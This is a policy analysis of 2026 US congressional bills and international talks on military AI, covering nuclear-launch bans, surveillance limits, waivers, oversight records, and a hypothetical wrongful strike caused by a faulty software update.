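| Senate committee draft | Bans certain uses, in less specific terms than its rivals | Bans AI decisions to launch or detonate | No waiver for its bans |
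| Senator Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act | Bans using AI to monitor people in the United States | Bans AI decisions to launch or detonate | The defense secretary can waive the limits on autonomous weapons |
| Senator Gillibrand's bill | More specific than the committee's draft | Would also ban AI for nuclear targeting | Some notices to Congress can come late |

The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, Kirsten Gillibrand's bill in the U.S. Congress, goes furthest on nuclear weapons. Its ban covers any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", but a person can still make that decision because of a machine's mistake. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. A launch ban like the bill's would not have applied to the satellite system, which only gave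 a warning.

Gillibrand's ban on using AI for nuclear targeting would cover another part of the process. Under the committee's draft, software could select every target in a war plan as long as a president ordered the launch. With only minutes to decide, the president could hardly check the list. But a broad ban might also stop planners from using AI to find a city hospital they had overlooked near a target. Neither bill's ban is as broad as the Biden administration's 2022 policy, under which it promised to keep a person involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

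The committee's looser wording on surveillance matters because of the dispute over bought data. If a ban doesn't mention commercial location records, government lawyers can argue that buying them and searching them with AI isn't surveillance.

Elissa Slotkin's waiver would require the secretary to find "extraordinary circumstances" and show that the weapon's error rate was no higher than that of trained people doing similar work. Early tests of Maven, which recommends targets and would not need the waiver, suggest that the error-rate condition could be hard to meet. According to Just Security, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and only 30% of the time in snow. The result of the Pentagon's comparison would therefore depend heavily on the weather during testing.

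Two other bills focus on responsibility. Senator Adam Schiff's would require a named commander to answer for each attack or class of attacks, and would require systems to be tested in places with a realistic civilian presence. A bill by Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton would require the Pentagon to study whether people lose skills when they work with AI. Such a loss would weaken other safeguards, because an officer who has forgotten how to read a radar image can't correct software that misreads one.

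### The December compromise

The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, the Congressional Research Service reports. It is less prescriptive than the Senate committee's version. It would require the Pentagon to create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and to extend Directive 3000.09 to software that influences decisions about force. The Senate bill stalled on 14 July, when a motion to move it towards debate got 50 of the 60 votes it needed.

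Negotiators worked from the House's bill and a Senate text that only the committee had approved. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that both chambers published versions that day. The bill still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

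The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) keeps a Senate section on an alternative way to test some weapons. It also has sections on deputy directors for the Pentagon's test office, the availability of that office's annual reports, and a trial of automated data security for AI systems. The Senate committee's announcement omits the framework for human judgment, the incident repository and the nuclear-launch ban. The June text is therefore good evidence of what the committee wanted, but not of what will become law.

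### Too little protection or too much law

Civil-society groups mostly welcomed the Senate draft but wanted more. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged Congress to include robust limits in the final bill. Rocco's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* praised the draft's privacy assessments, incident repository and reviews of AI models. A critic of Slotkin's bill, quoted in Responsible Statecraft, objected that it never defines "appropriate" human judgment. The committee's list of what people must be able to do only partly fixed this weakness.

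Just Security finds larger gaps in the Senate bills. None systematically requires an assessment of how an AI system might harm civilians before the military deploys it, or an investigation when it contributes to civilian deaths. An incident repository could therefore include a software crash but omit a case in which the software worked normally and a tired reviewer approved a strike on a family. Few of the bills require reports of civilian harm or of people relying too much on the software.

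The bills also do little about the speed of targeting. US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times as many as they could process before Maven. A system could meet every requirement in section 1647 and still produce recommendations faster than anyone could check them. The bills concentrate on the decision to attack, although the mistake may come days earlier, when software flags a building as a target or classifies someone's daily movements as suspicious. They also rely on the law of armed conflict, which doesn't govern force outside an armed conflict. Just Security gives the example of US strikes on suspected drug traffickers at sea, which have killed more than 200 people.

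There is also a case against putting any of this into statute, because the Pentagon can revise a directive in months, while a law may outlast the technology it describes. A requirement for manual control that suits today's drones could be useless for a swarm, or could keep a better defence from troops who need it. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes its head, Eric Gastfriend, as saying that an early draft did too little to "supercharge adoption" of AI where it helps and too little to make the systems safe. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print* proposed a framework for deploying AI models rapidly alongside its update of the rules on autonomy.

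These rules are less likely to become outdated than those in most laws, because Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year and can correct last year's mistakes. Section 1647 also refers to Pentagon policies on cybersecurity and legal review "or successor" versions, so technical standards can change without a new law. Basic duties should still be written into law, since a defence secretary can't cancel them with a memo. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both chambers' bills as part of a wider effort to check the Pentagon's power over policy. A sensible statute would require records, incident reports and accountable commanders, and leave details such as display design or test length to the Pentagon.

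Legislators also have a diplomatic motive. Zaza Tsotniashvili, an academic in Georgia, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that Congress was responding to concern, including among allies, that the United States could be "legally and ethically exposed" if autonomous systems killed civilians with no clear human decision-maker.

### What other states have agreed

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is a set of voluntary commitments. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but not China or Russia. Endorsing states promise to conduct legal reviews, train users, test systems throughout their lives and keep the ability to switch them off. An early draft also called for human control over nuclear weapons decisions, but the final version left that out. The declaration has no inspectors and no procedure for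 complaints. An ally that has endorsed it can still cite it when questioning the United States about its practices, because both have made the same commitments.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) bring in more countries but have lost support among the most powerful. The hosts of the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, did not invite Russia. China joined that summit's call to action but declined to endorse the more detailed blueprint that 61 states supported in Seoul in 2024. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed the final document, and the United States and China were not among them.

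Governments discuss a binding agreement mainly in Geneva, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, the convention's members agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block the result.

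Russia has argued for years that existing law is enough, and in 2024 it was one of only three states to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution calling for more talks. China says it supports a ban, but only on a very narrow class of weapons. In a 2022 paper it defined "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as those that are lethal, work without any human involvement, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that go beyond what people expect. The loitering munition would fall outside that definition because its crew can send an abort command. In November 2024 presidents Xi of China and Biden of the United States both affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

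Even a binding treaty would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but whether a drone waits for human approval before attacking depends on its software, which its owner can change after the inspectors leave. States could instead agree to keep tamper-resistant records of each attack and show some of them to an investigator after a disputed strike. But this would reveal how their weapons choose targets, which is what they most want to hide.

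### From a wrongful strike to a corrected system

A hypothetical case shows how overseers would have to combine their records and powers. Twelve brigades use the same program to recommend targets, and each gets 100 recommendations a week. A software update incorrectly merges two address databases, so one recommendation in 500 now points to the wrong building. Five weeks later, one brigade destroys a warehouse that the program has labelled a drone workshop, killing fourteen people who were packing flour for an aid group.

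The brigade first assesses the strike as a success because the building collapsed. Two days later, a local journalist publishes the names of the dead, and the aid group produces an email in which it gave the military the warehouse's coordinates. The brigade commander suspends the program and orders the staff to preserve its logs, which the system might otherwise delete after 30 days.

A military lawyer compares the log with the target file and finds that the report of a workshop was about a different street. The officer who approved the strike had seen the program's label but not the original report. An engineer reruns the request on the old version of the software and gets the right address, which shows that the update caused the fault. The engineer can run this test only because the log recorded the software version and the inputs.

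On average, each brigade would have had about one such error in five weeks, and could easily have dismissed it as a typing mistake. The twelve brigades together would have had about 12. If reviewers caught half of them and reported them all, the incident repository would hold six near misses, all dating from after the update, and anyone who searched it could have seen the pattern before the strike. The other six errors would have got past the reviewers. One was the warehouse, so investigators have to look for about five more wrong buildings, some of which the brigades may already have hit.

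A headquarters above all twelve brigades now has to suspend the address function everywhere and recheck every target that used it. The supplier's engineers need an example of the fault, so an official authorized to declassify information removes the real locations and sends them a test case. The engineers correct the merge, and testers run the new version on old recommendations and a fresh set of difficult addresses. Two brigades then use it for a week before the rest get it back.

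| Overseer | Records it needs | Power it needs | How secrecy could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | The near-miss reports and the names of those who received them | To question staff and the supplier | The secretary blocks the inquiry to protect intelligence |
| Congress | A summary of the fault and its effects across all brigades | To withhold money or require regular searches of the repository | Members can't consult outside engineers |
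| An ally with the same program | The faulty version number and a way to test for it | To suspend its own copy | The warning is for US eyes only |
| A court | The approval record and the warnings before the strike | To order disclosure | The government claims state secrets |
| Journalists and the families | An official admission and the reason for the strike | To request documents and publish them | The Pentagon withholds the whole file |

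The inspector general might find that six soldiers had reported the problem but nobody was responsible for reading their reports together. Because no software change would fix that, the headquarters would have to assign someone to search the repository every week and give that person the authority to suspend a function in all twelve brigades.
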